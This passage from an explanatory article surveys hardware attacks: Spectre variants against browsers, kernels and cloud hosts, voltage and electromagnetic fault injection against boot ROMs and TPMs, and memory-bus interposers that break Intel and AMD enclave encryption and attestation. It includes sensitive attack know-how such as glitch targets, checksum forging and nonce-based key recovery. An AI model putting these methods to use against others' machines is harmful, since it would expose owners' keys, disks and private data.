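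Finally, developers can put untrusted code in a separate process, a running program with its own page tables. A bounds-check attack inside one process can then reach only that process's memory. Using separate processes takes more memory and makes the machine switch between processes more often.

### The 2019 argument

McIlroy and colleagues concluded that software has no complete defence. Their reasoning begins with what it means for a processor to be correct. Call the state that a program can see σ and the processor's full internal state, including the cache and the predictor, μ. A function *R* gives the visible state that belongs to each internal state:

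$$R(\mu) = \sigma$$

Many internal states of the processor correspond to the same visible state σ. Suppose μ₁ and μ₂ are two of them, and a certain table entry is in the cache in μ₁ but not in μ₂. A correct processor gives the same answers from either state, but a program reads the entry sooner from μ₁. A program with a clock can therefore tell which state the processor was in, which is one bit of information that σ does not contain. Any machine that works faster by remembering what it did before leaks information this way, so the leak is not a manufacturing error or a bug in one chip.

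Making timers less precise does not work well either. Browser makers tried it, but McIlroy and colleagues showed that a program can amplify a tiny timing difference until even a coarse timer can measure it.

They then showed that, on most processors of the time, this could be combined with the processor's guesses to let a program in almost any language with a timer build what they call a universal read gadget, a routine that reads any address in its own process. This works even in languages whose rules normally stop a program from reaching data that does not belong to it.

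Each defence was partial. Masking handles wrong guesses at checks, but a processor also guesses about other things, such as whether a read depends on an earlier, unfinished write. Stopping that kind of guess with fences could require one before every vulnerable read. A variant 2 attack can also make the processor jump past a fence or mask to the instruction it was meant to protect. Google therefore stopped relying on the programming language to keep web pages apart and moved Chrome to separate processes.

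The paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It covers hostile code that shares a process with secrets on 2019 hardware, and it does not rule out a better processor. Putting the code and the secrets in separate processes also depends on the processor to keep one program's predictions from affecting another. Attacks since 2019 have tested both parts of that advice.

### Code that still shares a process

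Firefox has not finished putting every website in its own process. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), from a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes a new variant 2 attack that could exploit this gap. It targets just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs and reuse the memory of code they no longer need. When new code replaces old code at the same address, the processor may still hold a prediction for the old code, which makes it briefly run the new code from the wrong starting point.

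VUSec's test in Firefox's JavaScript engine suggested that an attack could leak tens of bytes per second, though the group did not build a complete browser attack. It also tested Oracle's GraalVM, which can run untrusted code and masks every memory access to contain Spectre. The researchers made the processor jump past the mask, as predicted in the 2019 argument, but the engine's own activity erased the stale predictions before the researchers could use them. VUSec thinks better timing might overcome this.

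Cloudflare Workers runs small programs from many customers on shared servers. To avoid the overhead of a separate process for each customer, Cloudflare used dynamic process isolation, which moves a program into its own process only if it behaves suspiciously. In August 2026, researchers reported that the deployed version was insufficient and allowed a leak of about 12 bits per second.

### Attacks on the kernel

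The kernel has always been separate from ordinary programs, so attackers have concentrated on the predictor that both use. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, August 2026) traces the sequence of attacks and defences since 2018. Retpolines worked until Retbleed, an attack that made the processor mispredict returns as well. AMD responded by cleaning the prediction for returns on entry to the kernel, but an attack called Inception corrupted it again afterwards. AMD then recommended Safe RET, which cleans the prediction immediately before each return.

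Intel's newer processors use hardware to separate the kernel's predictions from those of ordinary programs. Researchers got around this by manipulating the processor's history of recent branches, and Intel responded by clearing or isolating that history. In 2025, VUSec's *Training Solo* described an attack that makes the kernel itself train the predictor to guess the kernel's branches wrongly. According to the paper, the attack works even if the separation is perfect, because no prediction has to pass between programs and the kernel.

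Branch Privilege Injection is an attack from ETH Zurich, described in a paper that Semiconductor Engineering dates to August 2025 (*Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)*). Modern predictors attach a privilege level to each prediction so that the kernel does not use one made by an ordinary program. But Intel's processors update the predictor slightly late. If a program enters the kernel before an update is complete, the processor can give the program's prediction the kernel's privilege level.

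Flushing stored predictions has also failed. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes an attack by one process on another that worked because faulty microcode in two Intel processor designs left some predictions in place after a flush.

Most of these defences clean or isolate the predictor slightly before the kernel uses it, and Trujillo and Yan's attack, Interrupt Injection, exploits that gap. With Safe RET, the gap is two instructions long and usually lasts tens of nanoseconds, according to MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. The researchers made the processor handle an interrupt during the gap. An interrupt is a short pause in which the kernel deals with something else, such as a timer that has run out, and any program can set a timer. The kernel's code for handling the interrupt then spoiled the predictor again. Even after the researchers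 widened the gap by slowing the processor down at that point, only 5% to 12% of their interrupts landed in it.

Their test machine had an AMD Zen 2 processor, and The Hacker News' *New Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026) confirms that it ran Linux 6.14 with every default defence against variant 2. The attacking program had no special rights and first had to find the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises at each start. It succeeded in all ten attempts, in a median of 548 seconds. It could then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes on average, it also found the file that holds the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. The researchers also caused wrong guesses in the kernel on Intel processors, but did not build a complete attack there.

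VUSec's complete version of Branch Target Reuse, published in September 2026, targeted Linux on recent Intel processors. The kernel accepts small filter programs from ordinary users and compiles them, which gave the attackers the just-in-time compiler they needed. They read kernel memory at 8 bytes per second and followed the kernel's own records to the password hash. ilSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux* gives the average time as three minutes on one Intel design and five on another. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* reports more than 5 kilobytes per second for the same two designs, which is hard to reconcile with VUSec's description of a slow leak. The lower figure seems safer to use.

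Cloud companies have a similar problem with the virtual machines they rent out. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) reported VMScape, an attack in which a customer's virtual machine read the memory of the host program running it. The attack leaked 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, and the leaked data included the keys for an encrypted disk.

Processors from newer companies have the flaw too. RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company can use to design a chip, and many people had assumed that its simpler processors were immune. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers from CISPA in Germany and KU Leuven in Belgium found all the major Spectre variants in chips from SiFive and T-Head. On T-Head's Xuantie C910 they read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Existing defences do not carry over directly, because RISC-V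 chips differ so much and software has few ways to find out how they work inside.

### What an attacker can read at these speeds

These rates are slow by the standards of modern computing, but some secrets are small enough to read quickly. At 5.47 bytes per second, reading a 32-byte encryption key takes about 5.9 seconds, and reading a gigabyte takes almost six years.

| Attack | Bytes per second | 32-byte key | One gigabyte |
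|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workers (2026) | 1.5 | 21 seconds | 21 years |
| Interrupt Injection, AMD Zen 2 (2026) | 5.47 | 6 seconds | almost 6 years |
| Branch Target Reuse, Intel (2026) | 8 | 4 seconds | 4 years |
| VMScape, AMD Zen 4 (2025) | 32 | 1 second | 1 year |
| RISC-V, Xuantie C910 (2026) | 338 | 0.1 seconds | 34 days |

These times leave out errors and preparation. If Interrupt Injection reads each byte correctly with a probability of 0.9197, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 32 bytes right in one pass is 0.9197³², or about 7%. An attacker who read the key five times and kept the most common value for each byte would need about half a minute and would get the whole key right more than 85% of the time.

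Finding the key takes much longer than reading it. In the MIT experiment, working out the kernel's location took about nine minutes, nearly a hundred times as long as reading a key. An attacker also has to know what to look for. A password hash is easy to recognise because the file that holds it has a known beginning, whereas an encryption key looks like random data. VUSec's attack was quick because it used the kernel's list of running programs to find the right part of memory, and so needed to read only a small amount of data to get there.

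Even then, the attacker must still guess the password behind the hash, which may be impossible if the password is strong. The attacker must also already be able to run code on the machine, as Linuxiac points out, so physical access alone does not help, just as with Rowhammer.

### How well the fixes have kept up

Defenders have so far found a mitigation for nearly every variant, often before the attack became public. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that Linux developers added their fix in July 2026, about two months before VUSec published. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the kernel now flushes the predictor before it reuses memory for compiled code. Oracle randomises the location of GraalVM's code, and Mozilla is prioritising separate processes for websites. Intel fixed the 2025 attacks with microcode. *VMScape*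 found that flushing the predictor only at certain moments would stop the attack it describes, with little slowdown in common situations. Cloudflare has also made fixes, and The Hacker News reports that nobody accessed customer data.

In August 2026 a researcher showed how to chain pieces of code together during transient execution. AMD replied in *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) that this builds on known flaws and that the existing guidance still works.

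Spectre is manageable on a well-maintained computer, because the fixes arrive as ordinary updates and the attacks in this section are all laboratory demonstrations. This is consistent with the 2019 argument that software would have no complete fix, and several of the fixes listed here repair earlier ones.

The response to Interrupt Injection was less complete. MIT EECS reports that AMD released a patch, which owners get through operating system updates. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists four generations of processors, Zen 1 to Zen 4, although the researchers demonstrated the attack only on the first two. AMD attributes the problem to how Linux implements Safe RET. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) states that existing guidance covers the behaviour, that Intel has seen no complete attack on its processors, and that it plans no further guidance. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance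 does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences do not stop the attack. Arm told them it does not actively protect against this kind of leak.

Clearing the branch predictor again after the interrupt should work on AMD processors. On older Intel processors, it might make the attack more reliable, because it would leave the history of recent branches in the same state every time, as the attack requires. Newer Intel processors have an instruction that should help. Blocking interrupts while the kernel is running would make the whole machine less responsive.

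A new processor could prevent these leaks more fully than any update to an existing one. *Granite* (2026) describes a research design with machine-checked proofs about what its timing can reveal. Its branch predictor records only public information, so an attacker who studies its guesses learns nothing secret. Adding the predictor took less than a day and required no change to the specification. Interrupts were harder to handle because they can cancel an instruction that seemed certain to finish, so the designers had to change both the specification and their proofs.

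Commercial processors are far more complicated, and their hardware protections have a poor record. *CCX* (2026), a study of protected memory areas on Arm processors, uses two of Arm's newer hardware features to defend against Spectre but warns that most such countermeasures have proved insufficient over time.

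## How fault injection makes a chip skip its checks

In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip from outside for a tiny fraction of a second, at a moment when a mistake would be useful. This takes physical access, often for hours, but no account or password. Unlike Rowhammer and Spectre, it usually doesn't require the attacker to get a program to run on the target machine.

A processor runs on a clock signal that ticks hundreds of millions or billions of times a second. At each tick, its circuits store the result of the step they have just completed. Transistors switch more slowly when the supply voltage falls, so if it dips for an instant, some signals may not have arrived when the clock ticks, and the chip stores a wrong value. Making one tick come early has the same effect because the signals have too little time to arrive. Attackers can also hold a small coil over the chip and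 send a pulse of current through it. The pulse's electromagnetic field induces currents in the wiring underneath and upsets the voltages there. Engineers call any of these brief disturbances a glitch. A short enough glitch does no damage, and the chip carries on with the wrong value.

The consequences depend on which value is wrong. Instructions are stored as numbers, so a chip that misreads an instruction carries out a different one. Suppose an instruction copies a value into register 13, one of the numbered slots where a processor keeps the data it is working on. In binary, 13 is 1101. If a glitch makes the chip read those four bits as 0000, the value goes into register 0 instead. In some processors, register 0 holds the address where the program will continue after its current task, so the program then jumps to whatever address the copied value gives. Often the misread instruction does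 nothing important, and the effect is the same as skipping the original one.

Attackers usually target the signature check at start-up. The check involves a lot of arithmetic, but it ends in a single decision to run the software or stop. An attacker who makes the processor skip that decision does not have to forge a signature, which would be practically impossible. The check happens at almost the same moment after every start, so the attacker can work out when to inject the fault, and after a failed attempt only has to restart the chip and try again. A successful attack gives the attacker control before the operating system has loaded.

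Attackers also target a chip's fuse settings, which it copies into ordinary storage when it starts. A glitch can corrupt the copy. In 2019 a researcher known as LimitedResults used this method to read secret keys out of the ESP32, a cheap chip with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, as Delvaux, Mune and colleagues (2024) recount in *Breaking Espressif's ESP32 V3*. Corrupting the copy can also reopen a debug port that the manufacturer has locked.

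### The odds

Most glitches fail, because the disturbance has to come at the right time with the right strength. But the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An attack that rarely succeeds can still be practical for someone with an hour alone with the machine. Suppose each attempt takes one second and has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that 3,000 attempts all fail is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding within 50 minutes. Reaching 99% takes about 4,600 attempts, or 77 minutes.

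Success rates can be higher than that in practice. Delvaux and colleagues achieved about 2% on the ESP32, at 3.4 attempts per second. With those figures, the formula gives a 95% chance of success after 149 attempts, or about 44 seconds.

The formula leaves out the search for settings that work, which usually takes much longer than the final attack. The researchers had to trace the chip's start-up code, try many different timings and move the coil over the chip's surface in a grid before they reached 2%. A fairly large part of the surface worked, but the timing had to be much more exact.

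### Opening AMD's security module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component that stores encryption keys and releases them only under certain conditions, such as when the start-up software is unchanged or the user has entered the right PIN. Windows 11 requires one. BitLocker, Windows' built-in disk encryption, normally relies on the TPM to unlock the disk at start-up without user input.

TPMs used to be separate chips, and an attacker could read keys from the wires connecting them to the processor. Most newer PCs run the TPM as firmware on a small security processor inside the main chip, so those wires no longer exist. To keep its data when the power is off, the TPM stores it encrypted on the flash chip that also holds the BIOS. In AMD's design, the encryption keys come from a secret that is different in every processor.

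In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin published faulTPM, an attack on this design. When AMD's security processor starts, its boot ROM loads AMD's public key from the flash chip and compares the key's fingerprint with one fixed in the ROM. The researchers put their own key on the flash chip and briefly lowered the voltage during the comparison, which made the boot ROM accept it. The boot ROM then ran code they had signed, which gave them what they needed to decrypt everything the TPM had stored.

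The equipment cost under $200. With practice, the team could carry out the whole attack on an unfamiliar machine in two to three hours. The processor's secret never changes, so an attacker has to glitch the processor only once. An attacker who returns to the machine only has to read the flash chip again, and the remaining steps take about 15 minutes. Someone could therefore extract the secret before the machine reaches its owner and use it much later.

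The attack opened BitLocker disks that relied only on the TPM. If BitLocker is set to ask for a PIN at start-up, it also uses the PIN to encrypt the disk's key a second time. An attacker who has opened the TPM must still guess the PIN, but can do so on another computer with no limit on the number of guesses. A short numeric PIN therefore gives almost no protection, while a long passphrase still protects the disk. At that time, the Linux disk-encryption tool systemd-cryptenroll did not use the PIN in the encryption, so opening the TPM was enough to unlock the disk. Its developers could correct this in software.

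AMD could not correct the underlying weakness in its Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The researchers expected a fix to require new circuits or a new boot ROM, and to come with the next generation at the earliest. The older Zen 1 processors have a boot ROM bug that lets an attacker run code without injecting a fault.

### Making the module forget wrong guesses

A TPM makes short PINs reasonably safe by limiting guesses. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows configures the TPM to lock after 32 wrong guesses and then allow one more every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years.

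In November 2026 Werling, Prein and colleagues, also at TU Berlin, showed how to reset the count of wrong guesses in *Hello Again*. Some of them had worked on faulTPM, according to TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job*, but this time they did not need to decrypt the TPM's data. The count is part of the encrypted data on the flash chip, so an attacker can copy that data, use up the guesses, and put the old copy back.

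To prevent this, some flash chips have a protected counter that is only supposed to go up. The processor raises the counter whenever the TPM's data change. If the number stored in the data does not match the counter, the processor rejects the data as an old copy. The chip signs its reports of the counter with a secret key that it shares with the processor, to prevent forgery.

Flash chips from Winbond, which has over a quarter of the market, reveal this key when someone glitches their power supply at the right moment. The researchers think that the chip calculates the key in the same storage slot it uses to respond to status requests, and that the glitch stops it from clearing the slot before responding. With good settings, extracting the key takes about a second. Intel's firmware sends the chip the same starting value every time, so a key that leaks once remains valid.

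The researchers then removed the flash chip from a Framework laptop with an Intel processor and put a small circuit, called an interposer, between the chip and the board. (Similar devices can sit between the processor and main memory.) The interposer forged the chip's responses, and the laptop accepted the old data at each restart, which gave the researchers 32 new guesses at the BitLocker PIN. They made 34 guesses per minute, so trying every six-digit PIN would take 20 days.

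The researchers started 235 numbers below the correct PIN and found it in just under seven minutes, so they did not run the full search that the attack is said to cut from 19 years to 20 days. Twenty days is also the worst case, and the average would be about ten. But 19 years is too low for the Framework laptop, which allowed a new guess only every two hours rather than every ten minutes. Without the attack, a full search of that laptop would have taken 228 years.

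Werling and colleagues found a separate flaw in AMD's firmware. When the TPM's data change, the firmware sends the flash chip a request to raise the counter but never checks that the counter has risen. An interposer can hold back the request and report success. This works with any brand of flash chip and needs no glitch. On an HP laptop with an AMD processor, the researchers used the flaw to guess a Windows Hello sign-in PIN. Windows requires a restart after five wrong guesses, which slowed the attack, but trying all four-digit PINs would take 40 hours instead of 69 days.

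On two AMD desktop computers whose flash chips have no protected counter, writing back the old data reset the count without an interposer. Three Intel machines without the counter detected the same trick, apparently because Intel has an older protection.

| Flaw | What the attacker does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Winbond chip reveals its key | Glitches the chip, then forges its answers | A new chip design; on Intel machines, perhaps firmware that stops relying on the chip |
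| AMD firmware does not check the counter | Blocks the request to raise it | New AMD firmware, delivered as a BIOS update |
| Two AMD desktops have no protected counter | Writes back old data | None reported by late November 2026 |

Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that the only fix for the Winbond flaw is to replace the flash chip, and Werling and colleagues likewise say that only a hardware revision can remove the flaw. But owners may not be able to replace the chip on its own, because the processor accepts only the flash chip that the manufacturer paired it with. When the chip in the researchers' Framework laptop failed, they could not fit another one, and Framework told them that its repair process allows only replacing the whole board.

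A firmware update may get around the flaw on Intel machines. Werling and colleagues recommend that Intel use one to return to its older protection, which does not depend on the flash chip. They tried only the simple trick against that protection, so a more determined attack might defeat it. Intel has not announced such a change. On 16 November it pointed out that the research had not demonstrated a flaw in Intel's own components, and told customers to ask their PC makers about updates, according to unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026). Winbond was still examining the problem in late November and had given no date, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Откат чипа флеш-памяти сдвинул худший перебор 6-значного PIN BitLocker*.

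AMD has promised a fix for the unchecked counter, and its bulletin of 17 November gives target dates between November 2026 and February 2027, according to Unwire.hk. Tom's Hardware expects PC makers to pass the fix on slowly and doubts that many older machines will get it. The new firmware must also stop people from reinstalling the old version, or an attacker with access to the flash chip could bring the flaw back.

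### Attacks on the boot ROM

The faulTPM attack used a glitch to get past a check in AMD's boot ROM. After researchers had published several such attacks, Espressif tried to prevent them with a new version of its ESP32 chip in 2020. The new version reads important fuse settings more than once and lets owners permanently switch off the boot ROM's download mode, which loads software over a cable.

Delvaux and colleagues defeated this version with a single electromagnetic pulse. Their main obstacle was that the chip encrypts the software it keeps on an external flash chip. If an attacker changes the encrypted data, it decrypts to random data, so they cannot place useful code there without the key.

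The researchers found that they could control the checksum, a short number that the chip calculates before it checks a signature, to detect accidental damage to the data. If the checksum is wrong, the chip prints both the expected and the calculated value over a cable connection. With the kind of checksum that Espressif used, each change to the data alters the result in a fixed way, whatever else has changed, and the effects of several changes combine. The researchers damaged 32 blocks of the encrypted data one at a time and recorded how each changed the checksum. They could then solve a set of linear equations to find which blocks to damage together to get any checksum they wanted, without learning the encryption key.

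The researchers chose a checksum equal to the address of the download mode in the boot ROM. The pulse made the processor continue from that address instead of treating the number as a checksum. The chip then entered download mode, which its owner had permanently disabled. This let the researchers read the decrypted software and would also have let them run their own. As with nearly all fault attacks, they could not be certain which instruction had gone wrong, but the printed output gave them two likely candidates.

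Only a new version of the chip could remove the weakness. Espressif said in a 2023 advisory that the attack does not work on several of its newer chips. A researcher compromised one of those, the ESP32-C3, with a different attack, first measuring the chip's power use to recover an encryption key and then using a voltage glitch.

Some boot ROMs contain ordinary programming errors, which an attacker can exploit without a glitch. The best-known exploit of this kind is checkm8, which a researcher calling himself axi0mX published in September 2019. It affects Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the 8 and X. When an iPhone is in a special recovery mode, the boot ROM accepts data over a USB cable, but it can keep using a piece of memory after releasing it for other purposes. An attacker can put their own data in that memory and so get the boot ROM to run their code.

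Checkm8 let anyone with a cable and an affected phone run software that Apple had not signed. Enthusiasts used it to modify their own phones, and forensic companies used it to examine other people's. Apple could not repair the phones already sold. But the attacker needs the phone in hand, and has to repeat the attack after every restart to keep modified software running. The boot ROM has not changed, so it checks signatures again each time the phone starts.

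Checkm8 also did not reveal the passcode. From the iPhone 5s onwards, the Secure Enclave combines the passcode with a key built into the chip and limits how quickly anyone can guess it. Checkm8 attacks the main processor's boot ROM, so on these phones most personal data stayed encrypted until someone entered the passcode. On affected phones without a Secure Enclave, an attacker who controls the software can remove every limit on guessing except the delay of about 80 milliseconds that Apple built into each guess, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes takes about 13 minutes.

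Phones with the A12 or a later chip were safe from checkm8. The A12 and A13 lost that advantage with usbliter8 in June 2026.

Checkm8 works on every phone with an affected chip, because they all contain the same code. Glitches are harder to transfer from one device to another, and most of the published results come from single devices in a laboratory. Delvaux and colleagues attacked a development board after removing the metal cover over the chip, though they see no reason why a skilled attacker could not do the same to a commercial product. The faulTPM team completed its attack on one laptop and two desktop computers. Werling and colleagues carried out each of their two PIN attacks on one laptop, and the interposer they used on the AMD machine was too slow for the Intel machine, so they had to build another. An attacker who moves to a different model may have to find the right settings and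 connections again.

### How well the countermeasures hold

The most common defence is to repeat important checks. If an attacker needs two separate glitches to succeed, and each works 0.1% of the time, the chance per attempt falls to one in a million. At one attempt per second, reaching a 95% chance of success then takes 35 days instead of 50 minutes. The attacker also has to find settings for both glitches together, which is harder than finding them one at a time.

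In 2022 Ledger's Donjon, a security laboratory, failed to get the new ESP32's encryption key with electromagnetic pulses, probably because of the chip's repeated checks. It got the key in two other ways, once by opening the chip's package and injecting faults through the back of the silicon, and once just by measuring the chip's power use. Delvaux and colleagues succeeded with one pulse because they aimed at a step that Espressif had not protected. Repeated checks seem to protect the steps that have them, but designers have to guess which steps an attacker will choose.

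Another defence is to add random delays, so that the attacker doesn't know exactly when the check will happen. If the check is equally likely to fall in any of 100 time slots, a glitch aimed at one of them works 100 times less often. The 50-minute attack in the earlier illustration would then take about three and a half days. That helps against someone with brief access but not much against someone who has stolen the machine. The delay may also help less than this calculation suggests if the chip does something recognisable just before the check, because the attacker can use that to time the glitch. Delvaux and colleagues timed their pulses by watching the chip read from its external memory.

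Designers can also build in sensors that detect an abnormal voltage and reset the chip. Intel has added such circuits to the security controller in its newer chipsets, where its firmware TPM runs. The faulTPM researchers had recommended the same approach to AMD. But an electromagnetic pulse affects only part of a chip, so a sensor elsewhere could miss it.

A product's documentation doesn't reliably show whether such protection works. JEDEC's standard for the protected counter requires chips to handle increments "in a power glitch aware manner", and Winbond's data sheet repeats the requirement almost word for word. Werling and colleagues defeated the Winbond chip with a simple glitch anyway. They tried the same kind of glitch on two Macronix chips and found neither a leaked key nor a false counter, though they did not test those chips with electromagnetic pulses or lasers. A GigaDevice chip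 sometimes reported a wrong counter value, but the researchers saw no practical way to use this against a PC.

A longer PIN gives users some protection. In the attack on the Winbond chip, every guess has to go through the laptop, so guessing an eight-digit BitLocker PIN would take up to six years. Microsoft responded to the Windows Hello attack by raising its recommended minimum from four digits to six, which increases the maximum guessing time from 40 hours to 168 days. Extra digits help much less against faulTPM, because the attacker can test guesses on fast graphics cards elsewhere. Users of the affected AMD processors need a long passphrase of letters and numbers to keep a disk private.

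## Devices placed between processor and memory

An interposer can also sit on the memory bus, the wires on the circuit board that carry data between the processor and main memory. A server's memory modules usually plug into slots, so someone who opens the case can fit a small circuit between a module and its slot. What they gain depends on how the server encrypts its memory.

### Why servers encrypt memory, and what the designers left out

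Attackers can steal data from unencrypted memory by mounting a cold boot attack, recording bus traffic, or plugging in a device that reads memory directly. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) gives these attacks as reasons to encrypt memory. Cloudflare says it uses AMD's memory encryption to protect data on stolen servers, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

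Trusted execution environments (TEEs) also rely on memory encryption. Intel makes two kinds of TEE. SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects part of a single program, called an enclave, and TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) protects a whole virtual machine. The current version of AMD's SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization) is SEV-SNP.

Intel first built SGX for PCs, where it could encrypt up to 512 MB of memory. The server version had to handle up to 1 TB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes two protections that Intel gave up in the move to servers.

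Server memory encryption lacks randomness and freshness. It is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted form). Freshness guarantees that the processor reads the latest version of the data. Without it, an old value still decrypts as if it were current. AMD's design has both weaknesses too.

### A memory with four addresses

Imagine a memory with four addresses that each hold one digit. The table shows the digits and their ciphertexts at two times of day.

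| Address | Morning value | Morning ciphertext | Evening value | Evening ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | K7 | 5 | K7 |
| 1 | 5 | Q2 | 8 | M9 |
| 2 | 3 | T4 | 5 | H1 |
| 3 | 1 | B6 | 0 | R3 |

Someone recording the traffic sees only the ciphertexts. They can tell that address 0 has kept its value, because K7 appears twice, but not what the value is. Comparing ciphertexts from different addresses doesn't help, because the encryption depends on the address, so the digit 5 becomes K7 at address 0, Q2 at address 1 and H1 at address 2.

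But suppose the attacker can make the program store digits of their choice at address 1, perhaps by sending it ordinary requests. After trying all ten, they have a list of what each digit encrypts to at that address, in which 5 gives Q2, 8 gives M9 and so on. If the program later stores a secret digit there and the attacker sees M9, they know the secret is 8 without needing the encryption key.

Memory encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes. A block has 2^128 possible contents, too many to list, so an attacker can recognise the contents from their encrypted form only by first narrowing them down to a few possibilities. The attack would fail if the processor mixed a new number into the encryption at every write, because the same contents would then be encrypted differently each time.

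If the processor cannot check that data read from memory is the latest version written, an attacker can mislead it. Suppose address 3 records whether an outside engineer may log in, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the evening the owner withdraws permission, and the processor sends an encrypted 0 to address 3. An interposer discards that write, so the old ciphertext stays in place. At the next check the processor decrypts the old ciphertext, gets 1 and lets the engineer in. The processor cannot detect the problem because it produced that ciphertext itself.

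Researchers had warned years earlier that encryption alone might not stop someone who can alter memory. In *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms*, a team imitated AMD's memory encryption in software because processors with the feature were not yet available. They altered the encrypted memory of GnuPG, an encryption program, while it was signing, and recovered the user's private key even though they could not read the data they were changing.

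### Recording the traffic

A passive interposer only records what passes over the bus. Lee, Jung and colleagues used one in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020). The processor did not encrypt the addresses it sent to memory, so they could infer what a protected program was doing from the order of those addresses. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, so the attack seemed to require a well-funded laboratory.

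In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that this figure was far too high. Their first attack, WireTap, used second-hand equipment costing under $1,000 to record traffic to DDR4 memory on Intel servers. Old equipment cannot keep up with a modern server, so they slowed the memory down. Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that extracting an SGX attestation key takes about 45 minutes.

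Later that month the same group published TEE.fail, which did this on DDR5 servers for a similar price. According to a press account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes, presumably not counting the time needed to build the equipment and prepare the software.

TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. Intel's protections need memory spread over at least sixteen channels, and the equipment could watch only one, so the researchers made the operating system put the data they wanted on that channel. They also used the operating system to force data out of the processor's cache, because cached data does not cross the bus, and to control the pace of the protected program, so that they could match each part of the recording to a step in the program.

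Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted a key that Intel certifies for each machine. A protected Intel program uses this key to vouch for the keys that sign attestations. They recovered it by recording a single signature.

To sign a message with private key *d*, the program first picks a secret number *k*, which it uses only once. From *k* it calculates a number *r*, and from the message a fingerprint *z*. The signature consists of *r* and

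$$s = k^{-1}(z + r d) \bmod n$$

where *n* is a fixed public number. Anyone who sees the message and signature knows every term except *k* and *d*. Someone who also learns *k* can rearrange the formula and calculate the private key:

$$d = r^{-1}(s k - z) \bmod n$$

The attack gets *k* from how the program calculates *r*. The program processes *k* a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to look up an entry in a table it has just prepared. With four-bit groups, the table has only 16 entries, and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table entries and matched the ciphertext of each chosen entry against them, as the attacker matched M9 to 8 in the four-address memory. Each match gave them another piece of *k*.

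TEE.fail also worked on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, which have a feature that hides ciphertexts from the cloud company's software but not from someone watching the bus. The attack extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL's developers wrote that code to take the same time whatever the key is, which stops timing attacks but does not change what appears on the bus.

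### What a stolen attestation key is worth

A stolen attestation key can be more useful to an attacker than all the data on the machine it came from. Remote customers trust attestation only because nobody outside the protected hardware is supposed to have the key. An attacker who has it can sign a statement that a computer is a genuine Intel machine running approved software inside a TEE, when it is running whatever software the attacker chooses, without that protection. The customer finds the signature valid and sends the data.

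The false statement can come from a different machine than the one with the interposer. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, even a processor from another manufacturer can pass as a protected Intel one. Customers cannot protect themselves by insisting on the latest updates, because the researchers took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. Intel could presumably stop accepting a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

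TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, available on the H100, H200, B100 and B200, is meant to protect data while a GPU works on it. These GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer, but their attestation report does not state which virtual machine the GPU is serving. The researchers presented a valid report from a GPU in another computer as their own and passed Nvidia's check while running programs without any TEE.

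One of those programs was an interface to a language model. Its operator could have read everything while users believed their conversations were private. The researchers also attacked BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month as part of the system that assembles transactions for the Ethereum cryptocurrency. They showed that a dishonest operator could steal secrets and trade ahead of users without being noticed.

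Secret, another cryptocurrency network, keeps its transactions private with one master key that all its validators share. The researchers read a validator's own private key from the bus and used it to obtain the master key. The attack did not use Intel's attestation key, so protecting that key alone would not have prevented it.

### Changing the traffic

An active interposer alters what the memory receives. Battering RAM (KU Leuven, 2025) cost under €50 to build and worked on DDR4. It redirects some addresses so that two lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can use this to copy a protected program's ciphertext and put it back later, when the address belongs to their own program. The server version of SGX uses one key for all enclaves, so the processor then decrypts the stolen data for the attacker's program. The same method lets the attacker change protected data.

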